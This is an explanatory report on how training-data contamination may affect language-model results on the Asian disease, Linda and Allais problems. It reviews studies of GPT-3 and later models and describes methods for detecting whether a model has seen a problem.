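# Training-Data Contamination When Language Models Are Tested on Classic Behavioral-Economics Problems

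## The three famous problems and why a model may already know them

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the open web and books. Training-data contamination occurs when that text includes a problem later used to test the model, the problem's answer, or an account of how people responded to it. As with a student who saw the exam beforehand, a good answer might come from understanding the subject or from having read the answer.

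Contamination is a particular worry in behavioral economics, the field that studies how people's actual choices depart from the standard theory of rational choice. Psychologists and economists now give language models the same vignettes (short written scenarios that end in a question or a choice) that they once gave to undergraduates. Some want to know whether a model reasons well, and others whether it makes the same errors as people, since a model that did might stand in for people in a survey or an experiment. But the best-known vignettes are also the most often reprinted and explained, and three come up constantly: the Asian disease problem, the Linda problem and the Allais problem. For each, a model's training data very probably includes both the typical human answer, meaning the response most people gave in the original experiment, and the textbook answer, meaning the response or pattern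 of responses that probability theory or expected utility theory requires.

Expected utility theory matters for two of the three problems. It describes someone who assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

### The Asian disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave this problem to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in short classroom questionnaires. The United States is preparing for an unusual Asian disease that is expected to kill 600 people, and two programs have been proposed to combat it. One group of 152 respondents read about the programs in terms of lives saved. Program A saves 200 people for certain. Program B has a 1/3 probability of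 saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose Program A.

A second group, of 155 people, read the same scenario with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people die. Under Program D, there is a 1/3 probability that nobody dies and a 2/3 probability that 600 people die. Only 22 percent chose the sure option, and 78 percent took the gamble.

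With 600 lives at risk, saving 200 means losing 400, so A and C describe the same program, as do B and D. All four leave 200 survivors on average. The framing effect is the share of people choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the share choosing it under the loss wording, here 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman also saw the reversal among university faculty and physicians.

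They explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. Saving 200 lives for certain therefore feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, while 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths.

No respondent saw both wordings, so the evidence is a comparison between groups. Neither choosing A nor choosing D was a mistake, because the theory of rational choice allows any level of risk with people's lives, as long as the preference doesn't change with the description. Likewise, if a model picks Program A in the gain version, we can't infer anything about framing from that answer alone.

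### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictitious woman named Linda, "31 years old, single, outspoken and very bright". She studied philosophy, cared as a student about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable. The first was that Linda works as a bank teller, and the second was that she works as a bank teller and is also an active feminist. The second got 85 percent of the votes. It cannot be the more probable one. For any two statements A and B,

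$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A),$$

because $P(A) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ and not } B)$ and the last term is never negative. If 20 out of 1,000 women who fit the description work as bank tellers, then at most 20 of them are feminist bank tellers. This is the conjunction rule, and judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone is the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, meaning that people judge probability by resemblance. They had asked a separate group of 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of various classes, and 85 percent ranked feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. Across the statements about Linda, the average ranking by resemblance and the average ranking by probability correlated at .98.

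The 85 percent figure has become famous, but it belongs to one particular wording and one kind of respondent. The 1983 paper contains a whole series of others:

| Version of the Linda question | Respondents | Share committing the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements, the conjunction among them | 88 undergraduates without statistics | 89% |
| Rank the same eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
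| Choose between the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both statements on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate both, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for 10 dollars | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both statements on the scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

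So anyone who says a model is "as biased as people" on the Linda problem has to specify which people and which wording. A model that commits the fallacy half the time does so much less often than the students who chose between the two statements, but more often than the statistically trained graduates.

Researchers also disagree about whether the majority made an error. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig object that "probable" in ordinary English can mean plausible or well supported by evidence, and that a respondent who reads it that way breaks no rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated a related objection, that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". They tested this with the rating scale, because people who rate each statement separately have no reason to read it that way, and the fallacy was about as common. This doesn't fully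 answer the objection about the word "probable". In this report, the textbook answer is the one that follows from the conjunction rule, whether or not the students made an error.

### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais presented choices of this kind to economists in Paris in 1952 and published the problem in 1953. In the form usually quoted today, the first choice is between a guaranteed $1 million (1A) and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (1B). The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million (2A) and a 10% chance of $5 million (2B), and each pays nothing otherwise. Most people choose 1A and then 2B.

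To see what is odd about that, imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets and lay the gambles out by ticket:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1B | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| 2A | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2B | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, the first 89 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. The two choices differ only in this shared payoff, which is a million in the first and nothing in the second, so economists call them a common-consequence pair.

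The algebra is short. Write $u(x)$ for the utility of winning $x$ million. In the first choice the advantage of A over B is

$$u(1) - [0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)] = 0.11\,u(1) - 0.10\,u(5) - 0.01\,u(0).$$

In the second choice it is

$$[0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)] - [0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0)] = 0.11\,u(1) - 0.10\,u(5) - 0.01\,u(0).$$

The two expressions are identical. If their value is positive, the theory requires A both times, and if it is negative, B both times. No utility function is consistent with choosing the sure million first and the 10% chance of 5 million second, because the same value would have to be both positive and negative.

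A cautious person can turn down the B gamble in both choices without violating expected utility theory, even though B has the higher expected winnings each time (1.39 million against 1 million, then 0.5 million against 0.11 million). With amounts in millions and utility scaled so that $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, she prefers A in both choices whenever $u(5)$ is below 1.1, meaning that 5 million is less than 10% better to her than 1 million.

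The usual explanation for why people switch is that they are drawn to certainty. A 1% risk of ending up with nothing matters a lot to them when the alternative is a guaranteed million, but very little when the chance of nothing is 89% or 90% anyway. The 1981 paper on framing contains a simpler pair of choices that shows a similar pattern, and one participant in ten played for real money. Of 77 people, 78 percent preferred a sure 30 dollars to an 80% chance of 45. Of 81 others, 58 percent preferred a 20% chance of 45 dollars to a 25% chance of 30. The second choice divides both winning probabilities in the first by four, which should not change people's preferences under expected utility theory. Tversky and Kahneman call this phenomenon the certainty effect and credit Allais with discovering it.

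Allais thought that people's choices were reasonable and the theory was wrong. In his view, the disappointment of missing a guaranteed million is a real harm, and it depends on what else the gamble offered. So "textbook answer" again means only the answer that expected utility theory requires.

### One question or two

Unlike the other two problems, the Linda problem has a correct answer to a single question, which affects every test of a model. Whatever one believes about Linda, "bank teller" is at least as probable as the conjunction. Program A is a good answer to the Asian disease problem, and so is a sure million dollars to the first Allais choice, so in those two problems only a pair of responses can reveal an inconsistency.

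Memory could affect a model's results differently across these problems. On the Linda problem, a single remembered answer determines the result. On the Asian disease problem, a model that has only learned how most people answered each wording will pick A and then D, showing a framing effect without weighing the options. A model can also give consistent answers without understanding the problem. If it habitually takes the sure option, it picks A and then C and shows no framing effect, even if it has not recognized that the two wordings describe the same programs. On the Allais problem, a model that always chooses the higher expected winnings picks 1B and 2B, which is consistent with expected utility theory, without needing to recognize the common consequence.

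### What is in print

The canonical version of a problem is its wording and numbers as first published or as usually quoted. The Linda problem has two canonical versions. Respondents rank eight statements in one and choose between two statements in the other.

The problems are easy to find online. Futility Closet's blog post *The Linda Problem* (2011) prints the description and the two options, then gives the logically correct answer and the 85 percent figure in the next sentence. Rapaport's university course page, *Introduction to Cognitive Science* (2007), reproduces the ranking version in full and cites the original article. Later research articles also repeat the material. For example, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) restate the two-option question and the 85 percent figure near the start of their own experiment. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, which contains the Asian disease problem,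 has long been available as a plain web page on a site about voting methods. In JSTOR, a digital archive of scholarly journals, the phrase "Allais paradox" appears in no items from the 1950s, 143 from the 1980s and 190 from the 2010s. Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) brought Linda and Allais to a general audience.

All of this makes it very likely that any model trained on a large sample of the web has seen these problems, but it doesn't prove that a particular model has. Even if a model has seen them, that doesn't prove that a particular response came from memory, since the model could have read about the Linda problem many times and still work out the answer from the conjunction rule.

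The obvious remedy is to use an isomorphic variant, a problem with the same logical and numerical structure as the canonical one but different surface content. The 1983 paper contains a good example. Bill is described as 34, intelligent, unimaginative and generally lifeless, and respondents rank several statements about him, including "Bill plays jazz for a hobby" and "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby". Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 92 percent ranked the conjunction above the jazz statement, and 89 percent made the corresponding error about Linda. Changing the character made almost no difference to people's answers, as it should in a good variant. However, the Bill problem cannot serve as a fresh test of a model, because it has been in print as long as the Linda problem.

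### GPT-3 sits the experiments

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) made the problem plain to psychologists, though the study is now dated. Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books, as a participant in psychology experiments. They gave its largest version twelve classic vignettes, at a setting that makes the responses deterministic, and recorded one answer to each. Of the three problems above, only Linda was in the set.

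GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly, and Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like. On the Linda problem, it chose the feminist bank teller. It did better than people usually do on some other problems. When people are given a problem about a taxi accident, most ignore how common each color of cab is, but GPT-3 answered 0.4 (the exact answer is about 0.41). It also picked the right two cards in the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle that most people get wrong.

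GPT-3's twelve human-like answers out of twelve are less impressive than they sound, because Binz and Schulz counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. They noticed that any answer to a two-option question would qualify, so they added a third option in such cases. In their version of the Linda problem, shown in the appendix to their 2022 preprint, the third option is that Linda is a member of the NRA, the American gun-rights organization. That option is hardly tempting given her description, so GPT-3 was still unlikely to give an answer that didn't count as human-like.

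Then they altered some of the vignettes slightly, and the performance came apart:

- In the taxi problem every cab is green or blue. Asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black, GPT-3 gave 20%.
- In the card puzzle the visible faces show A, K, 4 and 7, and the right cards to turn are A and 7. When the same cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, the answer changed to A and K.
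- A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and the bat costs 1.00 dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 0.05, though the tempting answer is 0.10. Binz and Schulz changed the text so that the bat cost a dollar more than *the bat*, which makes no sense, and GPT-3 still answered 0.10.
- GPT-3 had correctly answered questions about which of several pills caused a death. With the pills recast as colored objects that make a box sound, it said that the green object alone would make a sound, and then explained why it wouldn't.

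The bat problem gives the strongest hint of recall, since GPT-3 still gave the famous wrong answer after the question had been changed so that it no longer made sense. But a reader who took the change for a typo and mentally corrected it could give the same answer. Most of these prompts are also not isomorphic variants, which change a problem's surface but keep its structure. The black cab prompt changed what the problem asked, and the impossible bat prompt broke the problem. Reordering the cards is the clearest case of changing only the surface. The failures show that GPT-3 was fragile, which one would expect from recall but also from weak reasoning. The study did not alter the Linda problem, so it cannot compare GPT-3's answers to the original and a new version.

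Binz and Schulz wrote that because many of the vignettes came from famous experiments, there was "a chance" that GPT-3's training data had included them or similar ones. Elsewhere in the paper they called this likely, but they did not try to find the texts in the training data. In the preprint they said more bluntly that one could not tell from the vignettes alone whether the model was parroting its training data or reasoning successfully.

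To avoid this problem, they switched from fixed vignettes to prompts generated by a program. They argued that this guaranteed that the problems were not in the training data. They ran four kinds of experiment this way, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles, on which the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people.

That is mostly right about the exact text of a prompt, but less so about the content. The gambles came from an existing research data set, and the tests for human biases reused problem pairs published by Kahneman and Tversky. One was a common-consequence pair with smaller stakes than the usual Allais gambles. The first choice was between a sure 2,400 dollars and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice removed the shared 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of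 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. According to the preprint's appendix, GPT-3 put a probability of 0.20 on the 2,500-dollar gamble in the first choice and 0.39 in the second. If its choice probabilities had depended only on the difference in expected utility, the two numbers would have been equal. The shift is in the direction Allais described, though GPT-3 favored the 2,400 dollars both times, so its preference did not reverse. These gambles had been in print for decades, so the result is open to the same doubt as the Linda answer.

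Changing only the story in a problem can evidently change a model's answers, which complicates the remedy. In an experiment where GPT-3 chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs, Binz and Schulz replaced the casino setting with one about investment funds and kept the underlying task the same. With one of the two sets of option labels they used, GPT-3 became more risk-averse and stuck more to the option it had seen more often. They suggested that this might be a sensible response, since stakes in finance tend to be high. A program had written the prompts for both settings, so verbatim recall is a poor explanation of the shift.

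## What a model can learn from published accounts of the experiments

GPT-3's extra caution in Binz and Schulz's investment-fund story probably wasn't a memorized answer, but it may still have come from training text, where people are often careful with their savings. So a model can learn several things from training text, and they affect a test in different ways.

The simplest thing a model can learn from published accounts is a problem's wording. A model trained on enough copies of the Linda problem can complete the description of Linda from its first few words. This doesn't determine how it will answer the question, but printed copies usually include the solution, which a model can also learn. A model that reproduces the answer attached to a familiar wording is relying on verbatim recall.

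A paradigm script is general knowledge of what a known type of experiment is supposed to show. Suppose Karl is 52, quiet and tidy, and spends his weekends restoring clocks. Is it more probable that he drives a bus, or that he drives a bus and belongs to a model railway club? Nobody has published an answer about Karl, but anyone who has taken an introductory psychology course will recognize what the question is meant to test. A model may have learned to do the same, and it could then give the expected answer without comparing the two probabilities. A model that has learned the script can still use it when new wording prevents verbatim recall.

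Finally, a model learns from text that has nothing to do with experiments. Surgeons reassure patients with survival rates, and gamblers regret the sure thing they gave up. A model trained only on such text, with every psychology book removed, might still prefer the sure option when a prompt describes outcomes as lives saved. That would not be contamination, since the data would contain neither the problem nor an account of its results. Researchers who use a model as a stand-in for people hope it has learned in this way, because a model that has learned only the published accounts could match human behavior on the famous experiments and still be useless on a question that nobody has studied.

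### Two famous answers to each problem

Accounts of the three problems usually give the typical human answer and the textbook answer close together, so a model can pick up either. For example, a model might commit the conjunction fallacy on 40 percent of problems it has never seen. Its error rate on the Linda problem would be zero if it had memorized "bank teller" as the solution, but 100 percent if it had memorized the majority's choice. Contamination can therefore make a model look more rational or more biased than it is on new problems, so a researcher can't correct for it by assuming that it always lowers the error rate.

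The answer a model recalls probably depends on the problem. Most accounts of the Linda problem present one option as correct. On the other two problems, the textbook answer only requires a pair of choices to be consistent, so the only specific answers to copy are the majority's choices. Recall should therefore make models look rational on Linda and human-like on the other two.

### A split between beliefs and preferences

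In the working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a split that looks much like this one. They asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sixteen questions from the psychology literature, and collected 100 responses to each question from each model. Six questions were about preferences (attitudes to risk and delay) and ten were about beliefs (mostly judgments of probability and quantity). A response counted as rational if it fit expected utility theory or the laws of probability, as human-like if it was irrational in the way most people are, and otherwise as "other". The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the systems tested are several generations old.

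For the four large models used as benchmarks, the table shows how many questions had a clear majority of responses in each category.

| Model | Preference questions answered in the human-like way (of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Both tendencies also grew stronger. The benchmark models were about 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give a human-like response to a preference question and about 41 points more likely to give a rational response to a belief question. Both changes are what one would expect if newer models have simply memorized more of the literature.

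The set included the Linda question with its original two options and almost exactly its original wording. All four benchmark models gave the textbook answer, "bank teller," 100 times out of 100. GPT-3 had earlier chosen "feminist bank teller." The improvement since then could have come from better reasoning or from memory of the published problem.

Neither the Asian disease problem nor the Allais problem was included. The closest problem is a pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both are choices between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first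 and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in every response, even though both choices appeared in the same prompt and the models could have noticed that they were equivalent. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both, which counts as rational but could equally be a habit of avoiding gambles.

Bini and colleagues offer two conjectures about the split but test neither. The first is that human-like preferences come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that adjusts a model toward responses that people rate highly. The second is that more training data and computing power help large models identify statistical truths. That effect is hard to tell apart from recall, since a larger training set contains more copies of the Linda problem as well as more statistics. Bini and colleagues did not check whether the models had memorized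 any of the questions.

One of Bini and colleagues' own questions casts some doubt on how much of the split recall could explain. The same 1979 paper reports that most people prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000. This is the pattern behind buying both lottery tickets and insurance. Bini and colleagues used the same numbers, and none of the four benchmark models produced the human pattern even once in 100 responses. So a question's appearance in a famous paper is evidently not enough to make a model give the typical human answer.

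To test beliefs, they also ran a forecasting task that had no published answer. They simulated hundreds of random series in which each value depends partly on the one before, showed six models a chart of the first 40 values, and asked for forecasts. People tend to overestimate how strongly one value carries over to the next. The three models they classed as smaller (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made the same mistake, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true strength. Recall of an answer can't explain that difference. However, the larger models did show the human error when they forecast five steps ahead or when the prompt gave more detail about the process behind the series. They were therefore less consistent on new material than their scores on the famous questions would suggest.

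The fresh evidence on preferences is weaker. Using charts of 1,000 real stocks, Bini and colleagues tested whether models invest more, as people do, when the most eye-catching days on a chart are good ones. On one of their two measures, the larger Claude and Gemini models leaned more in the human direction than the smaller ones did, while the difference between the GPT models was too small to be reliable. But the smaller GPT and Gemini models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, leaned the opposite way from people. When the reported coefficients are added up, only Claude 3 Opus is clearly on the human side, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are slightly below zero.

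Recall therefore remains a serious explanation for the perfect scores on the Linda problem and a possible one for much of the preference result, but it cannot explain the better short-term forecasts.

### Reading about a bias and then showing it

One result in the same paper suggests that an account of an experiment can affect a model even when the model is told to avoid the mistakes described. Bini and colleagues tried to reduce bias by telling models to act as rational investors. In one version, they added a summary of the 1979 paper, followed by an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of rational responses on three prospect-theory questions was about 29 percentage points lower than with the rational-investor instruction alone. The share of human-like responses was about 20 points higher, although that estimate is less certain. They attribute these changes to information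 overload. However, another long addition, a detailed four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, had no statistically reliable effect. That makes it more likely that the content of the summary was partly responsible.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied this kind of copying directly. They ran 100 separate sessions per condition with each of two models, ChatGPT-4o and Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5-72B.

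Their first two studies used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In Study 1 the prompt said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and in Study 2 that they preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The second choice isn't evidence that people prefer Tenits, since anyone would take 12 units over 11 of equal value. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units in one currency or the other. They favored the currency people had chosen about as strongly in Study 2 as in Study 1. This preference weakened but didn't disappear when following it meant giving up half the money. Yechiam and Tarabeih call the inference in Study 2 illogical. That seems a little harsh, because the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", and a human reader might well take the examples to show which currency people like.

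The later studies concern loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is the weight given to a loss divided by the weight given to an equal gain. A λ of 1 means losses and gains count equally, and a λ of 2 means losing a dollar hurts twice as much as winning one pleases.

To estimate it, Yechiam and Tarabeih offered coin tosses that paid $6 for tails and cost a varying amount for heads. A person who is exactly indifferent to a toss has λ × loss = 6, so λ is 6 divided by the loss at the turning point. Because the losses went up in whole dollars, they averaged the values on either side:

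$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{\text{smallest loss rejected}} + \frac{6}{\text{largest loss accepted}}\right).$$

Someone who accepts a $4 loss and rejects a $5 loss has a coefficient of (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35. Someone who takes exactly the bets that make money on average accepts a $5 loss and rejects a $6 loss, which gives a coefficient of 1.10. A coefficient of about 1.1 therefore need not indicate loss aversion.

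Study 3 gave the models fictitious results. Some prompts described an experiment in which most people turned down a coin toss to win $6 or lose $4. Others described people who mostly accepted the toss even when the loss was $6, and turned it down only when the loss reached $7. ChatGPT's average coefficient was between 1.22 and 1.26 after the first description and 1.07 after the second. Qwen's was 1.74 after the first and between 0.93 and 0.94 after the second. Copying the majority's choice on every toss would give 1.75 and 0.93 (counting one evenly split toss as accepted), so Qwen seems to have done little more than copy. The results were almost the same whether the prompt gave the number of participants as 10,583 or 43. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, since the behavior of 43 people could easily be a fluke.

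Study 4 replaced the fiction with three real meta-analyses, papers that pool the results of earlier studies. Brown and colleagues put the average human coefficient at 1.96 across 150 studies. Walasek and colleagues found 1.31 across 17. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown's data and found 1.07 for one set of lotteries, close to no loss aversion. The prompt contained only the title and abstract of one paper in Study 4a, and the full text in Study 4b, which used only ChatGPT. The table gives the two extremes.

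| Paper in the prompt | Human coefficient reported | ChatGPT-4o, abstract | ChatGPT-4o, full text | Qwen, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

When given the abstract that reported strong loss aversion, ChatGPT typically stopped accepting bets at a loss of about $4. When given the abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, it accepted roughly twice as many bets overall. Qwen's choices shifted in the same direction, but much less.

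Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, partly because the prompt in Study 4a told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". An abstract about loss aversion contains no information about what a language model should do with a coin toss, so a model that follows the instruction can do little except answer as the people in the studies did. Following the instruction may therefore explain part of the effect. It is a poor explanation for the result in Bini and colleagues' paper, where the instruction was to avoid the mistakes in the summary.

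A larger difficulty is that the papers were in the prompt, not in the training data. A few pages placed directly before a question may influence a model far more than the same pages among trillions of words of training data. Loss aversion is one of the best-known findings in behavioral economics, and ChatGPT-4o's training data very probably included many descriptions of it. Yet in the control condition, with no paper in the prompt, the model's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.09, about what a bettor who considers only average winnings would score. Those descriptions did not make it noticeably loss-averse, at least on these coin tosses. It may have learned the bias before a later stage of training suppressed it.

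### Pretraining or later tuning

A chat model first learns to predict words in a huge body of text (pretraining), then trains on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses (instruction tuning). Published accounts of the experiments appear mostly in the pretraining text. But instruction tuning could add biases of its own, since people wrote many of the example responses, and earlier work found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models than in their pretrained versions.

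Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, three times with different random seeds. They then scored the resulting twelve models on 32 biases, where 0 means no bias and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction. Models tuned on the same data should show similar biases if the biases come from instruction data, while models that share a pretrained model should do so if the biases come from pretraining.

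The pretrained model affected the biases more than the instruction data did. On the framing effect, the OLMo models averaged 0.52 after tuning on Tulu-2 and 0.47 after tuning on Flan, while the T5 models averaged 0.13 and 0.11. This test used workplace decisions and a different scale from the one for the Asian disease problem. Itzhak and colleagues also measured how well the models fell into groups across all 32 biases, using a score on which 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation. Grouping by pretrained model scored highest, at 0.10, which is still weak separation. Grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, and random grouping scored 0.01. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

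Fuller tuning may shift at least some biases a good deal more than this tuning seemed to. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used a lighter tuning method and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original version of T5 tuned on Flan has a framing score of 0.44, four times the average of 0.11 for their own versions.

The study also doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data. Verbatim recall is an unlikely source for 30 of the 32 biases, because their test scenarios came from a benchmark published after both pretrained models. Paradigm scripts and ordinary human writing both remain possible sources, since pretraining data contains both. The result also doesn't count against the conjecture that human feedback makes preferences more human-like, because the experiment swapped instruction data and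 did not vary human feedback.

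## Detecting whether a model has seen a problem

Publication dates made verbatim recall unlikely for most of Itzhak and colleagues' scenarios, but the Linda problem is older than every language model, so researchers have to look for signs of exposure instead. How they can do this depends on what the model's developer has released. A few developers publish the training text. Others release a model that anyone can run, so researchers can see the probability it assigns to each word of a prompt. With many commercial models, outsiders see only the text of the reply.

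### Searching the training text

If the training text is public, the most direct check is to search it for the vignette. This is difficult because these collections contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made the search fast with a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in a text.

A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. "The cat saw the dog" has five suffixes if we start one at each word, and in alphabetical order they are:

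- cat saw the dog
- dog
- saw the dog
- the cat saw the dog
- the dog

The two suffixes that begin with "the" are now next to each other. Sorting groups the suffixes that begin with any given phrase in the same way, whatever the phrase's length. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and calculates how many entries that range contains. It finds each of these two entries by repeatedly halving the list, so a list of 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 steps. On a corpus of that size, infini-gram counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total and put the search on a public web page.

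No one appears to have published a count of the Linda, Asian disease or Allais wordings in these corpora, although anyone could run the search in a few minutes.

An exact search misses copies of a problem that differ even slightly from the search string. Tversky and Kahneman describe Linda as "outspoken and very bright". *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (2024) reprints the sentence that way, but *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) has a comma after "outspoken" in what it presents as the original problem. A useful count therefore needs several search strings.

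Searching for shorter pieces makes this less of a problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, did so when they searched for questions from 24 standard AI benchmarks, using a more compact index that covers 46 terabytes of internet text. They took every 50-character piece of a question that starts at the beginning of a word, and calculated the share of pieces that occur at least once in the corpus:

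$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of pieces found in the corpus}}{\text{number of pieces in the question}}.$$

They called a question clean if η was below 20%, dirty if it was at least 80%, and suspicious in between. The description of Linda with the extra comma contains 29 such pieces, and the comma falls inside 7 of them. If a corpus contained only the same description without the comma, η would be 22/29, or 76%, and the description would count as suspicious rather than dirty even though the corpus contained the whole problem.

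Xu and colleagues found non-trivial contamination in 12 of the 24 benchmarks, and a large majority of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer. They searched for questions rather than answers because an answer is often a single letter or number, which would match many unrelated texts. So would "bank teller", the answer to the Linda problem.

It is also possible to start from a model's reply and look for its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. For the largest of these models that is 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from later tuning. The tool works in five steps:

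1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data, without letting a stretch run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to be there by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
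5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the prompt and the reply.

If a model explained its answer to the Linda problem in a sentence that also appears in a psychology textbook, OLMoTrace could find the textbook, but the match wouldn't prove that the model copied the sentence. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model solves a competition mathematics problem, and one line of its arithmetic appears word for word in the training data. Anyone who does the calculation correctly might write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of a model's reply.

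Exact matching works badly when someone has reworded the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, an exact-matching tool, on computer code after renaming the variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but became ineffective on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Exact matching would also work badly for a vignette with a new name and occupation, or for a textbook that describes the Linda experiment without quoting it, although a model could learn the expected answer from that description.

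### Measuring how well a model predicts the question

When the training text is secret but the model's probabilities are available, high confidence in an answer does not show that the model has seen the problem. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) gives the example of a long string of digits that repeats 178. Many models will continue it correctly with near certainty, although that exact string is very unlikely to be in their training data. *LogProber* therefore measures the model's confidence in the question's wording, which is partly arbitrary. A model could not work out by reasoning that Linda is 31 and majored in philosophy.

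Their method, LogProber, has four steps:

1. Run the question through the model and record the probability it gave to each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Take the logarithm of each probability. This is 0 for a token the model predicted with certainty and more negative for a less expected one.
3. Add up the logarithms from left to right. The running total starts near zero and can only fall or stay level. On unfamiliar text it keeps falling, while on memorized text it drops over the first few words and then flattens, because the model can predict the rest.
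4. Fit this curve to the running total, where x is the position in the question:

$$f(x) = -A\,(1 - e^{-Bx}).$$

The curve starts at 0 and levels off at −A, so A measures how unexpected the question is in total. B measures how quickly the curve levels off, with half the drop complete at x = (ln 2)/B. A low A could simply mean that the question uses very ordinary language. A low A together with a high B means that the little surprise there was came in the opening words, as one would expect if the model had seen the text before and could predict the rest.

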